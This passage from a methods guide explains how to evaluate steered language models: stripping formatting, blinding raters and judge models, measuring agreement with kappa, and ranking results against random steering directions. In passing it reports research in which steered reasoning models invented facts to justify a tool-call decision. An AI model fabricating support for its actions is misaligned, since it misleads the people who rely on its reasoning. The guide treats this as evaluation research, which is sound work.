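Layout alone raises the caution score by 0.3, even though the untreated wording is unchanged and has no warnings for the layout to make easier to see. Wording alone raises the score by 0.5. Together they raise it by 0.9, which is 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra 0.1 might come from the list making warnings easier to see, or from noise. If the difference between the two versions of an answer has a standard deviation of 0.6, the average over 60 answers has a standard error of about 0.08, so the test can reliably detect a layout effect of roughly a quarter of a point.

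The test needs only 60 new answers and is worth running even for a team that cannot score everything twice. If adding the layout does not change the caution scores, formatting is unlikely to explain much of a rise on the raw text.

### The limits of stripping

Removing list formatting can change an answer's meaning. Suppose a reply has the lead-in "Don't:" above two bullets, "cut past the boundary" and "burn the branches". The rules would turn it into "Don't: cut past the boundary. Burn the branches.", and the second warning would read as an instruction. Flattening a nested list can also lose meaning, because indentation may be the only sign of which steps apply to, for example, tenants and which to owners. The program should flag nested lists and any list under a negative lead-in, and a person who does not know which condition the reply came from should repair them by repeating the lead-in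 before each item.

Layout can also affect what readers do. Someone skimming on a phone may act on a bold "Do not sign" and miss the same words in plain type. Stripping the formatting leaves this effect out on purpose. A company that wants to know whether customers heed its warnings should test the formatted answers on customers.

Answers can still differ in length after their formatting is removed. If steering makes answers 50% longer, they have more room for warnings, and some judges may favour them for their length alone. Cutting every answer to the same length could remove warnings, which models often put at the end, so it is better to keep the full text and adjust for length in the statistical analysis. Stripped text can also keep traces of its old layout, such as a series of short commands, that may let raters guess the condition.

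Some studies set out to change formatting itself. Stolfo and colleagues wanted their models to produce bullets and JSON, so stripping the formatting from the answers would have erased the result. A firm whose system prompt asks for numbered steps should likewise count them in the raw text. It needs to strip the formatting only if it also claims that the numbered answers are more careful.

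## Hiding the conditions from the raters

A rater who knows that an answer came from the target condition may look harder for warnings in it, or give it the better score when unsure between a 2 and a 3, even after a program has stripped the formatting. Blinding prevents this by hiding from raters which condition produced each answer and what result the team expects.

### Unblinded raters in clinical trials

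Some clinical trials have used two sets of assessors for the same patients, one that knew who had received the treatment and one that did not. A consistent gap between their estimates of the treatment's effect is good evidence that knowing who had been treated biased the first set.

*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) combined 16 trials, with 2,854 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors scored outcomes such as facial wrinkles or the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. On average, the unblinded assessors found a treatment effect larger by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). This exaggerated the blinded estimate by 68%, but the size of the bias is quite uncertain because the interval for that percentage ran from 14% to 230%. In several trials, the blinded assessors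 worked from photographs or video while the unblinded ones examined the patient in person, which may account for some of the difference.

In the invented evaluation, if single caution scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, that bias of 0.23 standard deviations would be about 0.18 points. The averages for the random directions would also have a standard deviation of about 0.18, which combines true differences (standard deviation 0.15) and noise (standard deviation 0.10). Raising the score of a target with no special effect by 0.18 points would therefore increase its chance of a p-value of .05 or less from 5% to about 26%.

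An earlier review, *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012), covered 21 trials in which assessors made a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, by 36% on average. Yet in the 12 trials with data on agreement, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the difference in estimated effect. A team therefore can't rule out bias by showing that its unblinded raters mostly agree with blinded ones.

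Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer treatment failures than blinded ones in the treated groups, but only 18% fewer in the control groups. As with keyword tags, the difference between the groups' error rates distorted the comparison.

These findings apply to outcomes that depend on the assessor's judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no average effect of unblinded assessment in analyses that pooled subjective and objective outcomes. Blinding matters for scoring caution, which is clearly subjective, but is unnecessary when a program counts headings.

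### How a label changes a judge model's scores

Judge models can also change their scores when they are told where a text came from. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using material that had no writing style to recognise. Ten language models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The same models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 on four dimensions, first without labels.

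For each judge, the researchers used those first scores to find 40 pairs of sets similar in quality, one chosen by the judge itself and one by another model. The judge then scored every set under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so each label was true half the time. With three repetitions, this made 4,800 runs.

| Dimension | Change in score, "own" label minus "other" label |
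|---|---|
| Originality | +0.53 |
| Dimensionality (how far the elements depend on one another) | +0.57 |
| Coherence | +0.29 |
| Tellability (whether the story has a point worth telling) | +0.32 |
| Average of the four | +0.43 |

The true source made almost no difference (+0.02 on the average score), but all ten judges scored sets higher when the label said they were the judge's own ("own") than when it said they were another model's ("other"). Compared with their scores for unlabelled sets, six judges scored "own" sets higher and "other" sets lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "own" sets, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" sets.

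Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. A label can evidently raise one score in a rubric while lowering another, so a team could not correct labelled scores by subtracting a single constant.

The labels in this study were about authorship, so the results don't show how many points the word "steered" would add to a caution score. The researchers also did not check their story rubric against human ratings. But the change came from a few words at the top of the prompt, and leaving such words out takes almost no effort.

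### What to hide

Information about the conditions can reach raters in several ways besides an explicit label.

| Information | How it can reach a rater | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A spreadsheet column, or a label in the judge prompt | Give every answer a random code |
| Hypothesis | An invitation to "help test our cautious model", or a prompt that names the steering direction | Describe all the dimensions in the same neutral way |
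| Strength | Batches that run from weak steering to strong | Mix the strengths |
| Order of production | Row numbers and timestamps | Shuffle the answers and delete the timestamps |
| File names | "target_layer20_017.txt" | Rename each file with its code |
| Reference text | Two answers marked "before" and "after" | Show one answer at a time, or call them A and B in random order |

Raters have to know what they are scoring. They can see from the rubric's definition of caution that the team is interested in it, but the rubric also defines structure, legalism and fluency, and doesn't indicate which of the four scores the team expects to rise.

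### The procedure

After locking the rubric, the team fixes its rules for excluding answers and saves a dated copy of both. The rules should cover gibberish, off-topic answers and judge replies that a program cannot read. Exclusions decided later can easily introduce bias. Suppose the target's 60 answers average 2.7 for caution, and someone who knows the conditions decides that three answers with a score of 1 are off-topic. The average of the other 57 is 2.79, nearly one standard error higher, though the model has not changed.

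A program then gives each of the 6,060 answers a random code and shuffles them across conditions and prompts, using a new order for each rater and each pass. Raters often become harsher or more lenient as they go, so if the target's answers all came last, the drift would look like an effect of steering.

Someone who takes no part in the scoring or the exclusions should hold the key, the table that links codes to conditions, until the scores are final. This matters even when the only rater is a judge model, because the researcher who writes the model's prompt could look up the key and might reword the prompt until the target did well.

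Each judgement by a judge model should start in a fresh context, with the instructions, the question and one answer. If several answers share a context, the judge can compare them, notice that some have a common style, or adjust a score to fit the previous one. Chae and colleagues presented one set per run and shuffled the order of the dimensions each time. They did not test shared contexts, so their results can't be used to estimate how much sharing a context would matter.

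The key holder can release the key in two stages, first grouping the answers into conditions numbered 1 to 101 without identifying the target. The analyst learns which number is the target only after calculating all the averages and settling any remaining questions about exclusions. Hróbjartsson and colleagues took a similar precaution in their reviews. They blanked out any text, tables and graphs that compared blinded with unblinded results before colleagues rated features of each trial, such as how subjective its outcome was.

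The published account should state who was blinded, what they were blinded to, and how. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* looked at 18 trials in which assessors rated the patients. All 18 were reported as having blinded assessors, but five of the reports did not explain how the assessors were kept blind.

### Two judge prompts that identify the steered answer

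In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied a small reasoning model that often writes "wait" before it reconsiders a step. They looked for features, or directions in the model's activations, that make this word more or less likely, then steered the model with them. Some features appeared to make the model start over, and others to make it express uncertainty. To test four of these features on 100 mathematics problems, they asked GPT-5-nano to rate, from 1 to 100, how well each steered answer matched its steering direction.

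The judge prompt named the direction and labelled the two answers as before and after steering. It also included the instruction to "evaluate the consistency and strength of the steering effect", which assumes that there is one. The four features scored 83, 58, 31 and 36. The unsteered answers were not scored separately, so there is no way to tell how much of the 83 an ordinary answer would have received.

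After reading the answers, Troitskii and colleagues thought the judge's scores were too low and called them lower bounds. They may be right, since knowing the condition does not always raise scores. But if they also knew which answers were steered, their impression has the same weakness as the judge's scores.

The study's other measurements did not involve the judge. Accuracy stayed close to the unsteered 81% for three features and fell to 61% for the fourth, and the typical answer grew by 310 to 526 tokens, depending on the feature. These results are sound evidence that steering changed the model's output. The study was mainly about finding the features, and the adherence score was a supporting measure. It is a reasonable quick check on whether a feature roughly fits its description.

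In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues asked whether reasoning models decide on an action before they write out their reasoning. They steered two models towards or away from calling a tool, such as a search function. At the highest strengths, between 11% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model, the test and whether they steered towards or away from the call. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, with a similar activation norm, flipped none. They counted flips by comparing final actions, so a judge's expectations could not have affected the results.

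The judge models GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also assessed how the written reasoning had changed, assigning each steered answer to one of six categories, such as inventing facts to justify the action. The prompt labelled one answer as the baseline and the other as steered, and described the intended effect of the steering. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, but each answer kept its label, so this tested whether the judges favoured the first or second position, not whether the labels influenced them.

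A judge needs some reference point to describe a change, and the prompt sensibly told the judges to use only what was visible in the text and to choose "no meaningful difference" when the evidence was weak. The categories are useful for describing the reasoning after a flip. In one setting, both judges agreed on the category of 58 flipped answers, and they labelled 53 of those as invented support.

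It is harder to say how much steering increased such inventions. The prompt defined the categories as things the steered answer did, so a judge could not record invented facts in a baseline answer. Agreement between the two judges doesn't help, because both saw the same labels. Esakkiraja and colleagues could have called the answers A and B, asked the same questions about each, and then used the key to calculate the difference.

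### A blinded version of one prompt

The prompt used by Troitskii and colleagues is easy to blind. This version scores one of the behaviours they describe, starting again from an earlier point:

> You will read a maths problem, the opening of a solution, and a continuation. Rate how much the continuation goes back and starts again from an earlier point.
>
> 1: It never goes back to an earlier point.
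>
> 3: It goes back once, then carries on from there.
>
> 5: It goes back repeatedly, or drops its work and starts again from the beginning.
>
> Give 2 or 4 if the continuation falls between two descriptions. Write "cannot tell" if it is too garbled to judge. Copy out the words you based your score on, then give the score.

The judge then reads the problem, the opening and one continuation. The judge needs the opening to recognise an earlier point, and because the opening is the same in every condition, it doesn't reveal which condition the continuation came from. The judge would score untreated, steered and randomly steered continuations separately, and the researchers would then subtract the average scores. Other behaviours, such as expressing uncertainty, would each need their own version of the prompt.

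The original prompt let the judge compare the two answers directly. Having the judge choose between two unlabelled answers in random order would keep that advantage while hiding which condition produced each one.

### When the text reveals the condition

Blinding can fail even when every label has been removed. *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of vitamin C for colds in which the vitamin pills tasted sour and the placebo sweet. The vitamin seemed to work, but not among participants who had remained blind.

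Steering can also make answers recognisable from their wording. The target might make the model begin half its answers with "In the circumstances", and a rater who noticed this could soon pick them out. Mixing in the random controls makes the pattern harder to learn, because only 60 of the 6,060 answers come from the target, whereas half would if raters saw only target and untreated answers.

The usual test is to ask raters to guess. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed an index for this, which the team calculates separately for each condition:

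Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all raters.

In a trial each participant guesses once, but when each rater guesses about several answers, the denominator is the total number of guesses. "Don't know" counts in the denominator but not in the numerator. The index is 1 if every guess is correct, 0 if there are as many correct guesses as incorrect ones, and −1 if every guess is wrong.

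Suppose the invented team takes 60 answers each from the target, the untreated baseline and the random controls, shuffles them, and asks human raters whether each one came from the target:

| Condition | "Target" | "Not the target" | "Don't know" | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 33 | 12 | 15 | (33 − 12)/60 = .35 |
| Untreated baseline | 15 | 27 | 18 | (27 − 15)/60 = .20 |
| Random controls | 21 | 21 | 18 | (21 − 21)/60 = 0 |

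The question must have only two possible answers. If raters chose among all three conditions, random guessing would be right one time in three and give an index of −.33 instead of 0.

A positive index in one condition is weak evidence, because raters may just tend to answer "target". That habit would raise the target's index and lower the others by the same amount, so the target's index and a control's would sum to zero. *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy* reports a similar pattern. The index was .27 among patients who had the real treatment and −.45 among those who had the control treatment, because patients in both groups tended to think they had the real one.

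In the invented table, the target and untreated indices sum to .55, and the target and random indices sum to .35. The raters could therefore tell target answers from both kinds of control somewhat. If the guesses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the target's .35 would run from about .15 to .55. It should be wider because several guesses come from the same rater.

There is no agreed threshold for failed blinding. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* treats values between −.2 and .2 as random guessing, while *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network* accepts values up to .30.

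A rater who answers "don't know" may still have a suspicion. In *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, researchers made the undecided patients in a surgical trial guess which group they were in. The index rose from .15 to .38 in one group and fell from .31 to .08 in the other, but each group had only 13 patients, so a few guesses were enough to cause these changes. The team should let raters answer "don't know", then ask which way they lean, and report the index with and without these guesses.

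### Correct guesses and real effects

If steering makes advice more cautious, raters asked to find the steered answers will pick the cautious ones and often be right. An index of .35 could therefore mean that the intervention worked. Critics of such tests in medicine have also argued that people can identify an effective treatment by its effect.

People can also guess the condition from the outcome and get it wrong. Webster and colleagues describe a stroke trial in which doctors expected the drug sulfinpyrazone to work better than aspirin. The doctors guessed that the patients who did well had taken sulfinpyrazone, but aspirin was the more effective drug. Their guesses reflected their expectations and the patients' outcomes, so they were a poor test of whether the treatment assignments had leaked.

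Webster and colleagues recommend asking people why they guessed as they did. An explanation such as "it told the tenant to wait" suggests that the rater noticed the behaviour the team wants to measure, while "it keeps saying 'in the circumstances'" suggests a leak. The team can also check whether raters still recognise the target's answers among answers with the same caution and legalism scores. If they do, something besides the scored behaviour is probably giving the answers away. This check is imperfect because a rater's suspicion may already have affected the scores.

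If raters name a phrase that reveals the condition, and the phrase contains no advice, the team can delete it from a copy of the answers in every condition and have new raters score the copies. If the target keeps its advantage, the phrase did not cause it.

Raters should guess the conditions only after they have finished scoring, because the question reveals that some answers come from an intervention and, in this version, what it was meant to do. A rater who learned that halfway through would start looking for the intended effect and might score the remaining answers accordingly. By the end, raters will have forgotten most of what they read, so the team should show them the answers again. A judge model can guess in a separate call, but its success would show only that the text contains clues, not that the clues affected its scores. In the study by Chae and colleagues, a simple classifier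 identified which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. But without labels, the judges showed no consistent preference for their own sets once the analysis allowed for differences among judges and in set quality.

Keeping only the answers that raters failed to identify, as the vitamin C researchers did with their participants, would shrink a real effect in a steering study, because the most cautious answers are the easiest to identify. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably correct for this kind of bias once it has entered the data. It is better to find telltale phrases in the small trial, when the team can still choose a lower steering strength or give each rater fewer answers from the target.

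## Choosing raters and checking that they agree

A rater who doesn't know which condition an answer came from can still misread it, apply an anchor loosely or score it differently the next day. The team therefore has to choose its raters with their likely errors in mind, then measure those errors.

### Experts, lay raters and judge models

| Rater | Cost | Consistency | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
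| Expert, such as a solicitor | Highest | Usually good on technical points, less so on tone | Marks the quality of the law instead of the amount of it; overlooks legal language that seems ordinary to a lawyer |
| Lay rater | Lower, but grows with every answer | Depends on training and tires over a long session | Takes technical vocabulary for care; can't tell a serious risk from a remote one |
| Judge model | Very low | Often repeats its own score, but not always | Gives credit for disclaimers or layout, and may make the same mistake thousands of times |

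Lay raters are suitable for most of the invented rubric, because it concerns what an answer tells the reader to do, not whether the answer gets the law right. A solicitor is more useful for writing the anchors and settling disputes about legalism.

People could hardly score every answer in the invented evaluation, because its 36,360 judgements would take one person 606 hours at a minute each. Usually, a judge model scores every answer and people score a random sample from every condition. In the invented evaluation, people could score all 60 target answers, all 60 untreated ones and one answer from each of the 99 random directions. Two people scoring these 219 answers on four dimensions would make 1,752 judgements, which would take about 29 hours in total. They would score fluency last, on the raw text.

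The team should draw the sample before anyone sees the judge's scores. Picking answers whose scores looked odd would make the judge seem worse than it is. One answer per random direction is enough to check the judge on random controls as a group, but not on any single direction. If a random direction comes close to the target, people should score more of its answers.

### Agreement beyond chance

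The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which two raters give the same label. It can be badly misleading when the quality is rare. Suppose a person and a judge model each decide whether 200 answers leave the decision to someone else:

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: yes | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Person: no | 5 | 189 | 194 |
| Total | 6 | 194 | 200 |

The judge and the person agreed on 190 of the 200 answers, or 95%. But each marked six answers, and they had only one in common. A judge that marked no answers would have agreed with the person on 97%.

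Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Wan and colleagues used to compare their eight evaluators, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same proportion of yeses but assigned them at random. Here each rater says "yes" to 3% of the answers, so by chance both would say "yes" in .03 × .03 = .0009 of cases and both would say "no" in .97 × .97 = .9409. Chance agreement is the sum, .9418, and kappa is (.95 − .9418) / (1 − .9418) = .14. If each rater had said "yes" to half of the answers, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of .90.

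Kappa falls as a quality becomes rarer, even if the judge is no less accurate. A judge that catches 90% of the answers with the quality and wrongly flags 5% of the rest has a kappa of .85 when half the answers have it, but only .49 when 3% do. The team should publish the table of counts beside each kappa so that readers can see whether a low figure comes from mistakes or rarity.

### Agreement on scores from 1 to 5

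Ordinary kappa treats a 2 against a 3 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, use the common quadratic version, in which the penalty for scores i and j on a 1-to-5 scale is (i − j)²/16. A gap of one point costs 1/16, and a gap of four points costs 1. Weighted kappa is then

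κ = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance).

Suppose a person and the judge score 60 answers for caution. They give the same score to 36, differ by one point on 21 and by two points on 3. The average squared gap is (21 × 1 + 3 × 4)/60 = 0.55. If both sets of scores have the same average and a standard deviation of 0.8, pairing them at random would give an average squared gap of 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Quadratically weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of these two gaps, or 1 − 0.55/1.28 = .57. With only 60 answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly .4 to .7.

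A lenient judge might give every answer exactly one point more than the person does. The average squared gap is then 1, the expected squared gap is 1.28 + 1 = 2.28, and weighted kappa is .56, almost the same as before. The team should report the average signed gap between judge and person as well as kappa, because kappa alone can't distinguish constant leniency, which mostly cancels between conditions, from scattered mistakes.

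Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic, comparing observed with expected disagreement, but it allows any number of raters and works with missing scores. It is the better choice if raters often use "cannot tell" or if each scores only part of the sample.

No value of kappa is good enough for every purpose. The agreement between the two people is a useful comparison, since a judge is unlikely to match either of them much better than they match each other. *From Behavior to Mechanism* cites a multilingual study in which people agreed with one another at a kappa of .49 to .54 and with judge models at .31 to .49.

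### Agreement in every condition

A judge can agree well with people over the whole sample and still fail on steered text. Suppose the judge's caution scores average 0.2 points above people's on the untreated and random answers, but 0.5 points above on the target's. If the judge puts the target 0.5 points ahead of the random controls, people would put it only 0.2 ahead, and the other 0.3 is the judge's error. If the gaps between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of that 0.3 is about 0.12, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The team has to calculate kappa and the signed gap for each dimension in each condition, because this error can't be seen in pooled figures.

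A multilingual test by government AI institutes shows how such an error could arise. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) gave two open models harmful and harmless prompts in ten languages, and both a judge model and human annotators decided whether each answer was acceptable. The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%).

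The judge and the annotators disagreed most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. One user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the plan. The human labels were also imperfect, since most languages had few annotators and some annotators changed their minds on rereading. Still, a judge that accepts harmful answers because they contain warnings would be a poor rater of caution, because added disclaimers would raise the scores it gives, much as they trigger a keyword tag.

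*From Behavior to Mechanism* reports that agreement between judges differed by condition. Six models classified answers to ordinary prompts and to "steered" versions, which in this part of the study meant prompts that pressured the model, not changes to its activations. The judges' kappa was .912 when the prompts pushed a model to reveal its reasoning, and .397 on the ordinary versions. The study attributes the lower agreement to a different classification problem, but the rarity of the other categories probably contributed, since about 19 in 20 of the ordinary answers fell into one category.

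Agreement also fell as the distinctions became finer. For prompts that told a model to leave its values out of its reasoning, the judges could tell resistance from compliance (.900) and could usually tell the two forms of resistance apart (.812), but they could hardly separate three kinds of compliance (.406). The study based its claims on the distinctions the judges could make reliably, which is a sensible rule for any rubric.

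### Turning the scale upside down

A judge should score by the descriptions in a rubric, regardless of the numbers assigned to them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "very poor", and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They subtracted each reversed score from 6 to convert it back to the original scale. After conversion, the scores from a judge that followed the descriptions would be the same in both versions.

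Judges don't always repeat their scores even when nothing changes, so the researchers also ran the normal prompt twice. The effect of reversal is

Δ = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs.

Seven judge models scored texts from five benchmarks. Reversing the scoring scale lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of them. GPT-4o-mini gave summaries the same score 90% of the time when the prompt stayed the same, but 65% when the scale was reversed.

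The repeat run matters because raw agreement can rank judges wrongly. On the summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its scores 97.7% of the time with an unchanged prompt and matched its reversed scores 80.8% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Reversal therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by about 17 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 4, although the two looked equally robust when judged by their reversed scores alone.

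Six of the seven judges were least affected when scoring whether the source text supported a summary's claims, and most affected when scoring coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against something other than their own impression. In another benchmark, safety was among the most affected criteria despite fairly explicit rules. If the hypothesis is right, scores for caution may also be affected, because judging caution takes an overall reading of the advice.

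The invented team can check whether this affects its comparison by reversing the caution scale for the 219 answers in the human sample. If the target's advantage over the random controls stays about the same after the team converts the scores back to the original scale, the direction of the scale does not explain that advantage.

### Changing the words of the rubric

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) changed a safety policy from strict to lenient, and between 32% and 71% of the judges' verdicts flipped, nearly always in the expected direction, so the judges were responding to what the policy meant. But moving an exception to a different place in the policy, which should have changed nothing, still flipped 6% to 9% of verdicts. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites this paper and warns that judges' verdicts change with the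 wording of a rubric, and that judges broadly fail three tests of reliability, including one on changes of threshold. The paper's own results are more mixed than that.

*JudgeSense* (2026) found a similar weakness across 25 judges. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered agreement on all four tasks, even after accounting for each judge's inconsistency on identical prompts. The task with an ordered scale was the least stable, which raises concern about scores from 1 to 5.

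A judge can also respond too little to its rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 health conversations, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% flipped in the test with Gemma and 32.2% in the test with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and people checked them only by reading them, so some of the failures may come from bad reversals. The rates are still low enough to suggest that the judges often scored answers on a general impression.

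Adding information to a judge's instructions can affect its labels more than rewording the instructions. The judges in *From Behavior to Mechanism* saw a note on what each prompt was written to test. When the researcher had them label 216 answers again, they reproduced 96.3% of their labels with the same instructions and 86.6% without the note. In the category with the finest distinctions, removing the note lowered this figure by 16.7 points.

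The hypothetical team should write two or three differently worded versions of its caution rubric with the same meaning, and have the judge score the human sample under each. The average scores will differ slightly between versions, but the gap between the target and the random controls should remain. The team has to choose beforehand which version to use in the main analysis.

### Human scales and model scales

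Hong and colleagues describe a rubric as a "latent scoring structure". Its text names the qualities to score, but much of what human raters know, such as how good an essay must be to earn a 4, is in how they apply the rubric. A judge model can interpret the text correctly and still give a 3 to an essay that human raters would give a 4.

The researchers tried to close this gap by turning the rubric into a fixed checklist, requiring the judge to cite evidence, and then mapping its results onto the human scale using 200 human-scored texts. On student essays, GPT-4o-mini's weighted kappa with human scores was .458 when it gave each essay a score directly. Mapping those scores onto the human scale raised the figure to .541, and the full method reached .708. Correcting the mismatch of scales therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement. Dropping the evidence requirement lowered agreement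 only to .683, a difference within the margin of error. The judges were older models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, so newer ones may start closer to the human scale.

The mismatch can also vary by dimension. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), Gemma-4-31B gave higher average scores than four other judges on all five dimensions, but the judges' averages were much further apart for following the workflow and resolving problems efficiently than for keeping to the rules. Correcting a judge's leniency by the same amount on every dimension would therefore over- or under-correct some of them.

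Mapping makes scores easier to interpret, but using one map for all conditions can't correct an error that occurs only on steered text. The correction for keyword tags has the same limitation.

### When a model judges itself

A model may favour its own writing even when it isn't told who the author was. *From Behavior to Mechanism* checks for this by having all six models judge answers from all six, without names. The final label for each answer was the most common verdict among the five models that hadn't written it. The researcher then compared how often each judge disagreed with that label on its own answers and on the other models' answers.

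Across 18 combinations of judge and category, the difference ranged from −6.1 to +4.6 percentage points, and no judge leaned consistently either way. In the later experiment that steered Llama's activations, Llama was also a judge, and its votes on its own answers did count. Removing them changed no rate by more than 2 points. The check uses the six models' joint verdict as the standard, so it can't detect a preference they all share, and the study had no human labels.

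In the invented evaluation, one model writes all 6,060 answers, so a judge from the same family would be biased in favour of every condition. Most of this bias would cancel when the conditions are compared. But steering might make the answers less like the model's usual writing, which could reduce the bias more in some conditions than in others. It is safer to use a judge from another family, or at least to have one rescore the human sample.

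### When agreement is low

Suppose the two raters agree well on structure and legalism but reach a weighted kappa of only .35 on caution. The team should first read the answers on which the raters differ most. They may disagree about one kind of case, which a clearer anchor would settle. The team should revise the anchor using pilot texts and test it on new ones, because agreement on the texts that prompted the revision will look too good. This should all happen during the pilot, before the rubric is locked. If the rubric changes later, the team must score every condition again and say so in the paper.

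Adding raters helps if the disagreements are scattered. When single raters' scores have a reliability r, meaning the share of the variation that reflects real differences between answers, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If the scores of any two raters correlate at r = .50, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of .67, and the average of four has a reliability of .80. These figures assume that the raters' errors are independent. If half of the raters read "caution" as warning the user and the other half read it as sounding polite, adding more raters would make the average more stable, but it would still combine two different qualities.

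If neither remedy works, the team should report caution as unmeasured. It can still report legalism, or a coarser distinction that raters could make, such as whether the answer told the reader to act now. High agreement doesn't prove that a dimension is good, either. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes business evaluations in which some dimensions had almost no relation to the sales they were supposed to predict, and points out that raters can agree closely on such a dimension.

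### Errors that judges share

Averaging the scores of several judge models reduces the errors that differ between judges but leaves the ones they share. Suppose every judge overrates answers with disclaimers by 0.4 points, and each also makes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging nine judges cuts the random error to 0.6/√9 = 0.2, but the 0.4 remains. The five judges that Soumik tested for a preference for markdown all had a preference in the same direction, so their average would still have been +0.53.

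Kim and colleagues also note that averaging normal and reversed scores cancels their biases completely only if the biases are equal in size and opposite in direction, which reversing a scale does not guarantee. Averaging the two usually improved agreement with human ratings over a single run, but adding any second run might do the same. They therefore compared this mixture with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs, for four judges on five benchmarks. The mixture did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations. Gemma-4-31B gained 2.84 points of accuracy on one benchmark when a reversed run replaced the second normal one. Two reversed runs did almost as well as the mixture, so most of the gain apparently came from the reversed scale suiting that judge better on that benchmark.

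Judge models from different companies may share fewer errors than models from one family, but they were trained on much of the same text, and the team can't tell from their agreement alone what they have in common. The team would probably learn more from having a third person score the 219 answers than from adding a tenth judge model.

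## Analysing the scores, with a worked example

Once the raters have finished, the key holder groups the answers by condition and the analysis can begin. For each dimension, the team averages the 60 scores in every condition and subtracts the untreated average. Suppose the invented evaluation produces these differences for the target direction:

| Dimension | Raw text | Stripped text | Random directions that moved the stripped score at least as far (of 99) |
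|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | +1.20 | +0.20 | 14 |
| Caution | +0.45 | +0.30 | 31 |
| Legalism | +0.50 | +0.46 | 0 |

The main plan was to score structure only on stripped text. The team also had the judge score structure on the raw text of the target and untreated answers, to see how much of the change was in the markup. This took 120 extra judgements. Average fluency was 4.8 without steering and 4.7 under the target, so damaged text probably does not explain the other differences.

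### Ranking the target on each dimension

The rank p-value is (1 + b)/(m + 1), where b of the m random directions match the target. This gives

- structure: (1 + 14)/100 = .15
- caution: (1 + 31)/100 = .32
- legalism: (1 + 0)/100 = .01.

The team compared the absolute size of the changes, so a random direction that lowered caution by 0.30 counted as matching the target's rise of 0.30. Counting only rises would usually give smaller p-values, and doing so is fair if the team committed to it before seeing any results.

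Ranking conditions by the absolute size of their change can mislead when random directions mostly move a score one way, as in the story study by Jung and colleagues. If all 99 random directions had lowered caution by 0.35, a target that raised it by 0.30 would be very unusual, yet its p-value would be 1. The team could instead rank each condition by its distance from the average of all 100 steered conditions, including the target. If the random directions in the invented evaluation raised caution by 0.21 on average, the target's rise was only 0.09 higher, and this ranking would make it look even more ordinary. The team has to choose between the two rankings in advance.

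### Holm's correction

If a team tests three dimensions and the target is no different from a random direction on any of them, the chance that at least one p-value comes out at .05 or less is about 14% (1 − .95³, if the tests are independent). Holm's method keeps that chance at 5% or less. It doesn't require independent tests, which matters here because caution and legalism overlap. It works in steps:

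1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest: .01, .15, .32.
2. Compare the smallest with .05/3 = .0167. Legalism passes, because .01 is lower.
3. Compare the next with .05/2 = .025. Structure fails, because .15 is higher.
4. Stop at the first failure. Caution fails as well, because its p-value is larger still.

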